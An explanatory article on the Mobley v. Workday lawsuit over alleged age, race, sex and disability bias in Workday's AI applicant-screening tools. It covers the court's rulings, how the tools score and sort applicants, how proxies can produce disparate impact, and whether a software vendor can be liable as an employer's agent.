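# Mobley v. Workday: the lawsuit over AI screening of job applicants

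## The lawsuit and the law behind it

*Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* is a civil case in the US federal court in San Francisco about software that employers use to sort job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, filed it on 21 February 2023. He alleges that the artificial intelligence in Workday's recruiting products unlawfully screens out applicants who are Black, older or disabled. Applicants who later joined him added a claim on behalf of women. Mobley sued Workday, which supplied the software, rather than any of the employers that turned him down. This is unusual, and much of the legal argument has been about whether the law allows it.

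Workday, a California company, sells subscriptions to software for personnel records, payroll and purchasing. The company says more than 11,500 organisations use it, according to a court filing cited in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). The recruiting product runs the page on an employer's website where applicants open an account and upload a résumé. Employers can also switch on AI features that compare a résumé with the job posting, grade how well an application fits, or bring up people who applied before.

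The plaintiffs, citing a Workday witness, put the platform's 2024 volume at more than 356 million applications and more than 27 million job offers, according to Dayton's BIN 1340, in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). That is about 13 applications for every offer, so most applications on the platform fail whatever the software does. Some customers, including Baltimore City and Baltimore County, use Workday without its AI screening, according to officials quoted in The Spokesman-Review's *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims*. A person can therefore apply through Workday without getting an AI score from it, and this distinction comes up at nearly every stage of the case.

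### The applicants and their account

Judge Rita F. Lin took over the case in November 2023. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, Lin (2024) recounted Mobley's allegations. He earned a finance degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black men's college, in 1995, and has worked since 2010 in finance, IT support and customer service, including jobs with Hewlett Packard Enterprise and the Internal Revenue Service. Since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 positions at companies that use Workday's screening tools, and none of them hired him.

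For most of the applications, Mobley clicked on a posting at a site such as LinkedIn, was taken to a Workday page, created an account and uploaded his résumé, which listed Morehouse and his graduation year. A person or a program could infer his race from the college and his approximate age from the year. Many employers also required a Workday-branded assessment or personality test. Mobley alleges that people with depression and anxiety tend to do worse on these.

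While working for Hewlett Packard on contract, Mobley applied for a post there whose requirements, he says, matched those of the job he was already doing. He was rejected the next month. Another time, he applied for a customer service job at Unum at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later. Mobley (2025) gives the time of the rejection as 1:50 a.m. on 29 January 2022 in *Plaintiff Derek Mobley’s Notice of Motion and Motion for Conditional Certification*. A similar email, at 1:30 on a weekend morning, made him think "this is not a human," he told the Wall Street Journal in an interview quoted in Financial Express' *‘Job application rejected at 1:30 AM’*.

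The case now has three other named plaintiffs, Jill Hughes, Sheilah Johnson-Rocha and FaithLinh Rowe, according to *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026). Hughes, born in 1974, is a medical writer and project manager with more than 28 years of executive-level experience. She has applied for hundreds of jobs since December 2023. Some rejections came within hours, including one at 2:40 on a Sunday morning, and some cited a lack of minimum requirements when, by her account, she met them all. She also has a disability claim, based on asthma and a history of cancer, according to the trade news site HR Dive. Johnson-Rocha, who is over 40, also reports submitting hundreds of applications. Rowe, who is Asian American, filed her consent to join the age claim in May 2025, according to the docket on PacerMonitor.

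Emails at such hours are good evidence that a machine sent them, but weaker evidence of what made the decision. An employer's own pass-or-fail question, such as one about a licence or a work permit, could produce a refusal just as quickly as an AI score. In his motion, Mobley claims only that he got no interview for "most" of the jobs, so a few applications may have gone further.

Workday calls the claims false. In a statement printed by The Spokesman-Review, the company says that its AI recruiting tools "don't make hiring decisions" and that customers "maintain full control of their hiring processes." It also says the technology "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits," and that it rigorously tests its products to confirm that they do not harm protected groups. The point about protected traits is a good answer to an accusation of deliberate bias but a weaker one to the accusation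 that remains in the case, since a program can ignore race and age and still turn away more Black or older applicants. The test results would bear directly on that accusation, but the plaintiffs have not been able to see them. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that a magistrate judge held in May 2026 that attorney-client privilege protects the data.

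### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

US law recognises two kinds of job discrimination. Disparate treatment is intentional discrimination, in which an employer treats someone worse because of a protected trait. A supermarket manager who throws away every application from a woman is one example. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral practice has an unequal effect on a protected group. If the manager hires only shelf-stackers who are at least 180 centimetres tall, far fewer women than men will qualify. Women who challenge the rule need not prove that anyone intended to discriminate.

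Mobley first alleged both intentional discrimination and disparate impact. In July 2024 Lin dismissed the intentional discrimination claims because Mobley had not alleged facts showing that Workday intended employers to use its tools to discriminate. The case has since been only about disparate impact.

In a disparate impact case under Title VII, the main federal employment discrimination statute, the applicant must first show a significant disparity, identify the specific practice at issue and show that the practice causes the disparity. In the supermarket example, the applicant would present the hiring figures for men and women and show that the height rule explains the difference. The defendant must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity, for instance because staff have to reach a high shelf. If the defendant succeeds, the applicant can still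 win by showing that the defendant refuses to adopt a less discriminatory alternative that would serve the same purpose, such as a step stool.

Age claims differ after the opening stage. The defendant wins if it shows that the practice rests on a reasonable factor other than age. The factor need not be necessary, and the applicant cannot defeat this defense merely by pointing to a better alternative. The same software could therefore disadvantage older applicants lawfully and Black applicants unlawfully, even if the two disparities were equally large.

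The plaintiffs now rely on four statutes. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans job discrimination based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, and the plaintiffs use it for their race and sex claims. The Age Discrimination in Employment Act of 1967 (ADEA) protects people aged 40 and over. The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) bans job discrimination based on disability, including the use of tests and selection criteria that screen out disabled people without a job-related reason. The plaintiffs also bring race, sex and age claims under California's job discrimination law, the Fair Employment and Housing Act (FEHA). The three federal statutes apply to employers, and Lin has let the federal claims against Workday go ahead on the theory that it acted as its customers' agent.

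### What the court has ruled on so far

Lin's best-known rulings in the case decide motions to dismiss. In *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, Bussing describes such a motion as a legal "So what?", in which the defendant argues that the law gives the plaintiff no claim even if everything in the complaint is true. Without hearing witnesses or weighing data, the judge assumes that the alleged facts are true and considers whether they make a violation plausible. Lin, following the Supreme Court, wrote that this standard requires more than a sheer possibility of a violation, but not a probability.

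How a complaint is drafted matters a great deal at this stage. Lin dismissed the first one in January 2024 because Mobley's own experience was too little to show a broad disparity and she could not tell whose use of the tools he was challenging, as Law and the Workplace's *Judge Grants Workday Inc.’s Motion to Dismiss in Groundbreaking AI Class Action* (2024) explains. Mobley rewrote it with details of individual applications. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces these laws, then filed a brief arguing that Workday could be liable, as Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024) notes. In July 2024 Lin let the impact claims proceed, citing the large number of rejections, the hours at which they arrived and the allegation that Workday's AI relies on biased training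 data. She based this ruling on the revised complaint, without new evidence about the software.

The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* follows the docket to December 2025, and the headlines in Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* cover much of 2026. With a few later reports they give this sequence:

- 21 February 2023: Mobley sues Workday.
- 19 January 2024: Lin dismisses the complaint and allows him to amend it.
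- 20 February 2024: Mobley files an amended complaint.
- 9 April 2024: The EEOC submits its brief in his support.
- 12 July 2024: Lin keeps the disparate impact claims and dismisses the intentional ones.
- 6 February 2025: Mobley asks to open the age claim to other applicants as a collective action, a group suit that each person must choose to join.
- 16 May 2025: Lin grants preliminary certification of that collective.
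- 29 July 2025: Lin rules that the collective includes people whom Workday's HiredScore AI features scored, ranked or screened.
- 12 November 2025: Mobley asks to add three named plaintiffs, a sex discrimination claim and claims under California law.
- 2 December 2025: Lin approves a plan for notifying potential members of the collective.
- 6 March 2026: Lin keeps the age claims but dismisses certain California claims and one plaintiff's disability claim, with a chance to repair them, as HR Dive reports.
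- 29 May 2026: Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler rules that Workday can withhold its bias-testing data.
- 22 June 2026: Lin lets the repaired California and disability claims proceed.
- 6 July 2026: Law360 reports that Lin has refused Workday an immediate appeal on the age claims.
- 14 September 2026: The plaintiffs ask Lin to certify the case as a class action.
- 7 October 2026: A court order confirms that more than 15,000 people have joined the age collective, according to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026).
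- 10 November 2026: Workday opposes class certification and asks Lin to break up the collective.

Lin has set a hearing on both of those requests for 9 March 2027.

### The news of June and July 2026

The order of 22 June brought the case its widest coverage of the year. Lin held that the plaintiffs could use California law against Workday even for applicants and jobs outside the state, because the company allegedly took part in the unlawful conduct from its California headquarters. She also allowed the claim that the software screens people out based on signs of illness, such as gaps in employment, to proceed, but dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds. *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, a Reuters report in Insurance Journal, described the suit as the first to broadly target the algorithms behind AI screening. It cited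 surveys showing that more than 80% of US employers use AI tools in hiring, and experts who said similar suits are rare partly because applicants don't know when employers use AI.

By 1 July, both the HR trade press and general outlets had covered the case, the former in Maurer's *The Workday AI Lawsuit Is a Wake-Up Call for HR* (2026). Black Enterprise's *Workday Loses Bid To Dismiss AI Hiring Bias Lawsuit* (2026) presented it as a test of whether the developers of hiring software, as well as the employers who use it, are responsible for discriminatory results. The refusal of an early appeal kept the case in the news the following week.

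The June order let claims go forward but did not decide whether discrimination occurred. IBTimes UK's *Is AI Rejecting Your CV Because of Your Age or Race?* stated this plainly, unlike many headlines. Bussing had compared the March order with the articles about it and summed up its effect as "not much, carry on." The June order did more, since it opened California law to applicants in other states, but it was also a ruling on a motion to dismiss.

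Accounts of the case often say wrongly that a judge has approved a class action, as ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’* did after the June order. In a class action under Rule 23 of the federal civil rules, a few named plaintiffs represent everyone in a class that the court has approved. Lin has certified no such class, and the plaintiffs did not ask her to until September 2026. In May 2025 she granted preliminary certification of the age collective, which is not a Rule 23 class. The confusion goes back at least to that ruling, when Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* used the wrong term in its headline, although its text correctly describes a conditional certification with a "low bar."

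Some accounts also wrongly give 1.1 billion as the number of plaintiffs. That figure is Workday's own count of rejected applications, which the website AI Standard of Care traces to a company filing. One person can have many rejected applications, and Mobley alone has more than 100. If everyone had applied as often as he did, the 1.1 billion rejections would come from about 11 million people. A little over 15,000 people have joined the age claim.

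## What Workday's tools do with an application

Three of Workday's AI features are now in dispute: Candidate Skills Match, HiredScore Spotlight and HiredScore Fetch. In their September 2026 motion for class certification, the plaintiffs argue that all three rely on historical hiring data and apply common screening logic across employers, according to a podcast by lawyers at Duane Morris. Workday's manuals describe the settings and the recruiter's screen in detail but include little about the models that produce the scores.

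### What the employer sets up first

Suppose a 52-year-old woman applies for a job as a payroll analyst. The employer has already written the job description, marked some skills as required and chosen the questions she has to answer. It may also have set up knockout questions, which end an application automatically if the applicant gives the wrong answer.

Workday's *Steps* (2024), a guide to advancing or declining candidates automatically, gives the example of a rule that declines people who are ineligible to work in the job's country. The employer writes each rule, attaches it to a stage of the hiring process and chooses what happens to applications that meet it. The software checks the rules in order, applies the first one that fits and ignores the rest. If the payroll applicant answers that she has no work permit, a rule like this can decline her as soon as she applies, without any AI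 score.

The rules can use information from the application, the job posting and the questionnaires, as well as assessment results if the employer creates a field for them. The guide doesn't mention AI scores, but Workday's *Steps* (2026), the setup guide for Candidate Skills Match, lists the score among a job application's data fields. An employer might therefore be able to write a rule that declines everyone with a low score, though neither guide confirms that the software allows it.

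### Candidate Skills Match

Candidate Skills Match compares the skills in an application with the skills in the job posting. Employers can turn it on or off, exclude particular locations and choose whether the resulting score appears in the recruiter's list of candidates. Customers on an older type of contract have to opt in. Those on the newer type don't, but they still have to configure access and add the score to the recruiter's screen.

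According to Workday's *Concept* (2023), an explanation of the feature for administrators, machine learning algorithms calculate how similar the two sets of skills are and give extra weight to skills the employer marked as required. The skills come from Skills Cloud, Workday's skills catalogue, which draws on public and purchased data sets. According to a Workday guide to the catalogue, the software reads the whole résumé, including employers, degrees, honours and publications, when it suggests skills for an applicant.

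The score doesn't depend on how recently the applicant acquired a skill, how long she used it or how many years she has worked. If the payroll applicant has 25 years of experience and a rival has two, but their résumés yield the same skills, the difference in experience doesn't affect the match. The tool therefore can't penalise age in some obvious ways, such as by marking down old experience, but it also gives older applicants no credit for their long experience, which is often their main advantage.

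A background process runs every hour, day and night, and scores most new applications. The recruiter then sees one of six labels: strong, good, fair, low, pending or unable to score. The recruiter can also open a list of the skills that matched and those the software didn't find, if the employer has enabled it.

A low score can mean a poor match, but the software also shows "low" or "unable to score" when the résumé or the job posting isn't in English, when either contains too little information about skills, or when it can't read the file format. A well-qualified applicant whose file the software can't read could therefore get the same label as an unqualified one. The court has said that a low score could count as the denial of a recommendation, so the parties may have to separate applicants who matched poorly from those who got the label for other reasons.

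Workday's two guides to Candidate Skills Match don't identify the type of machine learning model, the data used to train it, the exact weights or the cut-offs between labels. Workday does publish cut-offs for another product, which compares employees' skills with those their roles require. On that product's scale from 0 to 1, anything above 0.45 counts as strong.

### HiredScore Spotlight

Spotlight and Fetch come from HiredScore, which Workday bought in April 2024, more than a year after Mobley sued. Customers need a separate licence for them. Workday argued that HiredScore was a separate product on its own platform, but Lin included its AI features in the age collective.

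Spotlight grades how well an application fits a job, using more information than Candidate Skills Match does. According to a joint letter the parties filed in July 2025, quoted by PPC Land, its inputs are the job title and description, the location of both the role and the candidate, minimum years of experience or experience in an industry, education level and major, "and more."

In its HiredScore manual, Workday (2026) defines the grades as follows:

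| Grade | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| A | Meets or exceeds the basic requirements |
| B | Meets the basic requirements |
| C | Meets some but not all of the basic requirements |
| D | Doesn't meet the basic requirements |

Some applications get no grade, for example when the applicant attached no résumé, the software can't read the file, or the job is a campus or graduate position.

Spotlight's grading changed for some customers in August 2026. In a release note, Workday (2026) describes an optional version in which a large language model, the type of AI behind chatbots, checks the résumé against each qualification separately. Applicants who meet all the basic qualifications that the software can screen get an A or a B, and the rest get a C or a D. Preferred qualifications help separate A from B and C from D. The recruiter sees which requirements the applicant met, with an explanation for each.

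Employers that don't opt in keep the older method, which the note describes only as translating qualifications through "a fixed, preset framework." The age collective covers applications since September 2020, so nearly all the Spotlight grades at issue must come from the older method. The new explanations will therefore do little to show why someone got a D in 2024.

The recruiter sees applicants in a list that can be sorted or filtered by grade. Each applicant has a profile with a standardised résumé, for which the software calculates employment gaps and time in each position. The recruiter can change a grade and give a reason, move an applicant forward, or reject one or many at once by ticking boxes.

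The manual calls grades "the most efficient way to screen candidates" but warns that someone with a C or D may still be a great fit. It gives the example of an applicant with a bachelor's degree and eight years of more relevant experience, for a job that asks for a master's and ten years. Even so, a recruiter with 300 applications may fill the interview slots from the As and Bs and never open the rest. If the payroll applicant gets a D in such a pile, the recruiter will reject her without reading her résumé.

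Workday's *Reference* (2024), a list of HiredScore features, includes "Candidate Fast Lane", which can automatically advance top-rated applicants to the hiring manager's review. The list has no feature that automatically rejects low-rated applicants. But if the fast lane supplies enough good candidates, the employer may never look at the other applicants.

### HiredScore Fetch

Fetch starts with a new job and searches for people who applied to the same employer in the past. It can run automatically when the employer approves, opens or posts a job. The manual says that it compares the skills and experience in the job description with each person's HiredScore profile, latest résumé and past applications. It then gives the recruiter up to eight names, usually before new applications arrive, and the recruiter can invite those people to apply.

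The employer sets a maximum distance from the job, from 50 miles or kilometres to unlimited, and a maximum time since the person last applied, from one to four years. It can also exclude people it previously rejected for particular reasons. If the payroll applicant was rejected for one of those reasons, she won't appear in later searches, so a single rejection can affect her chances at several jobs.

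Related features let recruiters search the same pool with their own filters, find current employees for a role, or suggest up to four other openings for a candidate. Workday doesn't say how Fetch ranks people or what model it uses.

A person Fetch leaves out gets no rejection email, because she never applied for that job, and she probably won't know the search took place. This makes her harder to identify than someone who got a D from Spotlight. Her loss is a missed invitation, since she could still have applied on her own.

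### The Assessment Connector

In the earlier complaint, Mobley also alleged that the Workday Assessment Connector used machine learning to detect when an employer disfavoured members of a protected group and then recommended fewer of them. He linked it to pymetrics, a form of assessment which he said used "neuroscience data and AI". He alleged that the algorithms were trained only on data about an employer's current staff, so an employer with a mostly young, white workforce would get recommendations for more young, white applicants.

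At a 2025 hearing, Workday replied that the connector is only a bridge to third-party AI features. It offered no evidence for this at the time, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025). If Workday is right, the connector passes on another company's results, and the allegation about learning from current staff concerns that company's models. The connector isn't among the three tools that Duane Morris lists from the 2026 motion.

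### Why a midnight email proves little about AI

An applicant can get a late-night rejection without an AI score because of a knockout question, or because the employer declined people in bulk after filling the job. Workday's *Steps*, a guide to the bulk setting, describes a batch process that closes all remaining applications once the last opening is filled, with an optional delay. Employers can attach automatic messages to their reasons for declining people, as Washington State University has done.

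| Route to rejection | What the employer or recruiter does | Role of an AI score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Knockout question | Employer writes a rule in advance | None, if the rule uses only the applicant's answers |
| Job already filled | Employer turns on the batch process | None at this step |
| Bulk rejection | Recruiter selects applicants and rejects them together | Possible, if the recruiter sorted or filtered by score |
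| Individual rejection | Recruiter or hiring manager rejects one person | Possible, if the score affected who got a careful reading |

The rejection email may look the same in all four cases, so the plaintiffs need the employer's settings and the record of what happened to each application to tell the cases apart. The later dispute over the timing of rejections is partly about this problem.

### How software can sort by age without seeing it

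A tool that ignores protected traits can still produce unequal results because other facts on a résumé differ between groups.

In an invented example, the payroll job attracts 200 applicants who are equally good at payroll, 100 of them under 40 and 100 aged 40 or over. One payroll program became common in college courses about ten years ago, and 80 of the younger applicants list it on their résumés, compared with 40 of the older ones. A screening tool gives a good grade to everyone who lists the program and a poor grade to everyone else. The recruiter looks only at the 120 people with good grades and interviews one in four of them, without regard to age.

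As a result, 20% of the younger applicants (20 people) and 10% of the older ones (10 people) get interviews, although the tool never sees anyone's age and the recruiter treats everyone with a good grade alike. The program serves as a proxy, a feature that stands in for a protected trait.

The tool could have come to favour the program in two ways. One is training on past hires. If the employer used to recruit mainly from colleges, most of its successful applicants will have listed the program, and a model trained to predict who gets hired will score applicants higher for listing it. Deleting ages from the data won't help, and deleting the program may not help much either, because the model can use graduation years or other features that correlate with it.

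If a company's executives all went to Ivy League colleges and played lacrosse, software that learns from them may look for the same background, says Anthony May, a Baltimore lawyer quoted by The Spokesman-Review. Amazon had this problem with an experimental hiring tool that learned mainly from men's résumés and favoured men, according to PPC Land. Amazon abandoned the tool in 2017.

The same gap will also appear, even without past hires to learn from, if the employer lists the program as a required skill and the tool gives extra weight to required skills. That requirement may well be lawful if payroll analysts must use the program from their first day, but it would be much harder to defend if they could learn it in an afternoon.

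The plaintiffs' account goes beyond training data. They say that bias can also enter through the choice and weighting of inputs, the goal that the developers set for the model and the standards it uses to judge candidates, according to Maynard Nexsen's *Emerging Liability for AI-Driven Hiring Tools*. Workday's manuals support parts of this account and leave others open:

- **Learning from recruiters.** The HiredScore manual asks recruiters who remove a person from the Fetch list to give their reasons, because this helps the AI make more accurate recommendations. Recruiters' judgments can therefore influence the tool, including any biased ones. The manual doesn't explain how the software uses the reasons or whether Spotlight learns in a similar way.
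- **Neutral requirements.** The same manual suggests filtering for a master's degree to see whether the requirement raises or lowers the percentage of women among the applicants. So Workday itself tells customers that an ordinary job requirement can change the make-up of the pool.
- **Location and education.** Spotlight considers where a candidate is and what she studied. Both can correlate with race, though how much they affect a grade is not public.
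- **Employment gaps.** HiredScore calculates them and shows them to recruiters. This fits the plaintiffs' claim that gaps work against people who have been ill, but the manual doesn't say that a gap lowers the grade.

Employers can also hide names, contact details, colleges and previous employers from hiring managers. This may reduce bias in the manager's decision, but it may not affect the software's grade. The setting controls what the manager sees, and the manual doesn't say that it also changes what the software reads.

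None of this establishes that Workday's tools disadvantage anyone. That depends on the results for actual applicants.

### Do the tools recommend or reject anyone?

Workday told the court that it does not recommend applicants, screen them out, or assess or predict their likelihood of success in a role. Its marketing makes that position hard to maintain. Workday's product page *HiredScore AI for Recruiting* says that Spotlight "identifies top talent fairly and efficiently through unbiased, AI-driven candidate grading." Irit Lovenberg's help page *Spotlight* calls it "HiredScore's screening tool" and advises recruiters to sort applicants from A to D. Workday's 2026 datasheet *HiredScore AI for Talent* offers grades "to accelerate screening", though it adds that the software "augments human decision-making."

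Two other marketing lines in the case are weaker evidence than they look. The complaint quotes a promise to "reduce time to hire by automatically dispositioning or moving candidates forward," which could equally describe AI rejecting people or rules that employers write themselves. Lin also cited a line about "AI- and ML-driven job recommendations," which, read literally, means recommending jobs to people rather than people to employers.

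Lin's stronger point was about Candidate Skills Match. Workday said in its written answers that the tool determines how far an applicant's skills match the role, and Lin saw no explanation of why that wasn't an assessment. Workday appeared to argue that its AI doesn't recommend anyone because it can't reject an applicant unless the employer participates in some way. Lin wrote that even if this is so, the claim covers any participation by the AI in the decision, not just automatic rejection. She left open whether anything below "strong" counts as denying a recommendation.

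The complaint alleges that the tools rejected some applicants automatically, but the public manuals don't confirm this. They describe automatic rejection under employers' rules, automatic promotion of top-rated applicants, and grades that recruiters can use to decide whom to reject. For most applicants, the important question is probably how closely recruiters followed the grades. Workday says customers "maintain full control", but a recruiter with full control can still reject nearly everyone with a D.

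In its November 2026 filing, Workday said that most of its customers have never used Candidate Skills Match, according to a Reuters report carried in French by Boursorama. Many applications therefore can't have received a score from the tool, which matters for anyone whose claim rests on it. But the minority of customers who have used it could account for a large share of applications if they include the biggest employers, and the statement doesn't cover Spotlight or Fetch. Workday's statement should be checkable, because the company has acknowledged that it can see which customers have enabled its AI features.

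It is also risky to treat the tools as one system, because a finding about one wouldn't automatically hold for the others. Candidate Skills Match ignores years of experience, Spotlight considers them, and Fetch affects people who haven't applied for the job. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) notes that the court mostly refers to Workday's "AI recommendation system" without defining it.

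Lin wrote that if the software sorts applicants only by criteria that the employer alone selected, Workday is no more responsible than the maker of a spreadsheet. A work-permit requirement is clearly such a criterion. Candidate Skills Match is harder to classify because the employer chooses the required skills, but Workday's model determines which words on a résumé count as those skills and how much each one adds to the score.

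## Whether a software supplier can be sued as the employer's agent

The federal job discrimination laws in this case, Title VII, the ADEA and the ADA, cover employers and employment agencies, and all three define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. Workday says it is a software vendor, not an employer, an agent or an employment agency. If Workday is right, the federal claims fail no matter how unequal its tools' results are, because only the employers that use the tools could be liable, and Mobley hasn't sued any of them.

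A company counts as an employer once it has 15 employees, or 20 under the ADEA. Workday has far more than that, so its own staff could sue it as their employer. The dispute is about people who applied to other companies through its software.

### Three routes to the supplier

In his first complaint, Mobley sued Workday only as an employment agency. The statutes define an employment agency as anyone who regularly undertakes to procure employees for an employer, and Title VII and the ADA add anyone who procures jobs for workers. In January 2024 Lin found that Mobley had given too little detail. Law and the Workplace reports that he said little about how he had applied and didn't address whether Workday helps to recruit and select applicants. He also didn't allege whether the tools screened people by the employers' criteria, by Workday's own algorithms or by a mixture of the two, and the later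 argument about agents depended on that question.

By then Mobley's lawyers had raised two more legal theories. The first was that Workday is an indirect employer, a company that doesn't employ the applicant but controls access to employers that might. The idea comes from *Sibley Memorial Hospital v. Wilson*, a 1973 appeals court decision about a male nurse whom patients could hire directly. The hospital kept him away from female patients, and the court held that it could be liable even though it was never going to employ him. The second theory was that Workday is an agent, a company to which employers hand part of their own work.

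When Lin let Mobley rewrite the complaint, she told him what he would have to allege under each new theory, according to JD Supra's *OFCCP Week in Review* (2024). To sue Workday as an indirect employer, he had to allege facts showing that it controlled, took part in or interfered with the application process. To sue it as an agent, he had to allege that companies delegated control over hiring to it.

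Workday lost a smaller point in the same order. It had argued that Mobley couldn't sue over intentional discrimination because his earlier charge to the EEOC covered only disparate impact. Lin read the charge generously because people without legal training write such charges, as Karasik, Maatman and Schaller explain in *California Court Dismisses Artificial Intelligence Employment Discrimination Lawsuit* (2024).

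### The EEOC's brief and Workday's answer

Mobley's new complaint used all three routes, and the EEOC supported all three in its *Brief of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission as Amicus Curiae* (2024). The EEOC took no position on whether his allegations were true. The brief appears to be the EEOC's first amicus brief about bias in AI, according to Bloomberg Law's *Workday AI Bias Case Tests EEOC Definition of Employment Agency*.

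The EEOC spent about half of its argument on whether Workday was an employment agency. It wrote that such agencies typically assess candidates' qualifications, judge who suits a job and refer those people to the employer. Mobley alleged that Workday's software did all of this. The EEOC also argued that an agency can do this work after someone has applied. In *Dumas v. Town of Mount Vernon*, a woman applied to a county personnel board for a job as an assistant town clerk. The board tested and interviewed her and put her on the list from which the town would choose. The court called the board an employment agency.

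Workday had compared itself with Microsoft, which doesn't become a tax preparer when someone works out their taxes in Excel. The EEOC replied that Excel makes no decisions about anyone's taxes, whereas Workday's software allegedly rejects and advances candidates. The EEOC also cited a 1985 ruling by the US tax authority that a firm supplying tax return software to professional preparers is itself a tax preparer if its program goes beyond "mere mechanical assistance." The ruling helps the applicants only if Workday's tools do more than that.

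Workday argued that it isn't an indirect employer because it has no control over its customers, who can stop using its tools whenever they like. The EEOC answered that the hospital in *Sibley* didn't control its patients either, and that the relevant power was over the nurse's access to them. This is a fair reading of *Sibley*, but applying it to Workday depends on Mobley's allegation that nobody advances without getting past Workday's algorithms. According to Workday's manuals, recruiters can move any applicant forward, whatever their grade.

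The EEOC argued that Workday could be an agent because employers allegedly rely on its results to make at least some rejections, and Workday has the final say on those applicants.

Workday's response, filed on 23 April 2024, mostly objected to the EEOC's taking part in the case. It called the brief partisan and repetitive, Lexis Legal News reports, and complained that the EEOC had filed it days before Workday's reply was due. These objections don't address the EEOC's legal points. Workday addressed those in its motion to dismiss, where it argued that it doesn't procure applicants and doesn't exercise an "administrative function traditionally exercised by the employer," according to Workforce Bulletin's *California District Court Rules That Software Vendor Is Subject to Title VII*. On 2 May Lin accepted both the brief and the response. According to the docket kept by the Civil Rights Litigation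 Clearinghouse, she wrote that the EEOC's views would be useful on "issues of first impression," meaning questions that courts had not yet decided.

### How Lin ruled in July 2024

Lin ruled on the three routes in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). She rejected the employment agency route, to which the EEOC had given the most space. She read "procuring" employees as finding them, and Mobley had found each posting himself and dealt with Workday only after deciding to apply. Because screening people who have already applied isn't finding them, she dismissed the employment agency claims without leave to amend.

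Fetch looks for candidates among past applicants, so the plaintiffs might have a better employment agency argument about Fetch than they had about scoring. Workday acquired Fetch after Mobley filed that complaint, and the plaintiffs would need Lin's permission to bring the theory back.

The judge didn't decide whether Workday was an indirect employer, because the agent theory was enough for the federal claims to proceed. The plaintiffs could therefore still argue that Workday was an indirect employer if a higher court rejected the agent theory.

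Her argument for treating Workday as an agent begins with the statutes, which forbid employers to discriminate and define "employer" to include any agent of an employer. The statutes therefore forbid agents to discriminate too. Appeals courts in other parts of the country had already held agents liable where an employer delegated functions that employers traditionally perform.

Lin next asked whether Workday's customers had delegated such a function to it. Rejecting applicants or sending them on to an interview is part of hiring, and "refuse to hire" is among the first things that Title VII and the ADEA prohibit. Mobley alleged that Workday's software does this work. Lin wrote that the software takes part in the decision by recommending some candidates and rejecting others, rather than simply applying the employer's criteria "in a rote way". She relied on Workday's marketing and the night-time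 rejection emails, which were enough at the complaint stage. The plaintiffs will need much better evidence on this step than on the others.

Finally, Lin found nothing in the statutes that distinguishes a human delegate from an automated one. Courts had looked at what the employer delegated, not how the delegate did it. Her example was *Spirt*, in which an outside company ran a retirement plan and paid women less because its mortality tables differed by sex. The appeals court held the company liable as an agent without asking whether people or machines did the calculations. If Workday were right, Lin wrote, the company could have avoided liability by selling the employer a program that made the same calculations.

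She also thought Workday's position would leave a gap in the law. At the hearing, she described a hypothetical supplier that knowingly sells employers a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, when the employers don't know what it does. Workday's lawyer agreed that a claim of intentional discrimination against the employers would fail unless they knew. So without agent liability, it seemed that nobody would be liable.

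Lin's example is a good one, but it concerns intentional discrimination, and she dismissed those claims in the same order, leaving Mobley free to ask to reinstate them if evidence of intent turns up. For disparate impact, which requires no intent, the gap is much smaller, because rejected applicants could still sue the employers. They would lose the ability to bring one case against one company over rejections by a hundred different employers, which is a large practical loss.

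The agent theory also lets the plaintiffs sue Workday without first proving a case against Hewlett Packard or Unum, because an agent is liable for its own conduct. Mobley had also claimed under California law that Workday aided and abetted its customers' discrimination. For that claim, he had to show that particular employers discriminated, that Workday knew it and that Workday gave them substantial help. Lin dismissed the claim in the same order because Mobley had not identified wrongdoing by any employer.

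Cooley describes the ruling as the first by any court on whether the developers of hiring software can be independently liable for discrimination.

### From a spreadsheet to an automatic rejection

Lin used her spreadsheet comparison to explain why many software suppliers aren't agents. If an employer sorts applicants by birth date and removes everyone over 40, the maker of the spreadsheet isn't the employer's agent, because the spreadsheet plays no part in determining whom to hire. An email provider whose service carries the rejections isn't an agent either. The spreadsheet example involves blatant age discrimination, so whether a supplier is an agent depends on whether the employer or the software does the choosing, not on how severe the discrimination is.

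Most screening tools fall between a spreadsheet and a machine that rejects people unaided. In *Algorithm as Agent*, a 2026 Stanford Law Review essay, Chang proposes sorting them by "decisional weight," meaning how much the software's output determines the outcome in practice. Under this test, the supplier is an agent if recruiters approve the software's recommendations without real scrutiny, but not if they treat a recommendation as one input among several.

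Suppose a warehouse has 400 applicants and will interview 40 of them. The table compares four invented tools.

| Tool | What happens | Agent under Lin's 2024 wording? | Agent under Chang's test? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Licence filter | The employer requires a forklift licence, and the software removes everyone who says they have none | No | No |
| Score as a note | The supplier's model scores each résumé, but the recruiter reads all 400 and often picks people with low scores | Probably | No |
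| Score as a shortlist | The same model scores each résumé, and the recruiter opens only the top 40 | Yes | Yes |
| Automatic cut | The same model rejects the lowest 360 before anyone at the warehouse sees them | Yes | Yes |

The second row is "probably" because Lin counted both recommending and rejecting candidates as part of the delegated function, but didn't say how closely the employer must follow the recommendations.

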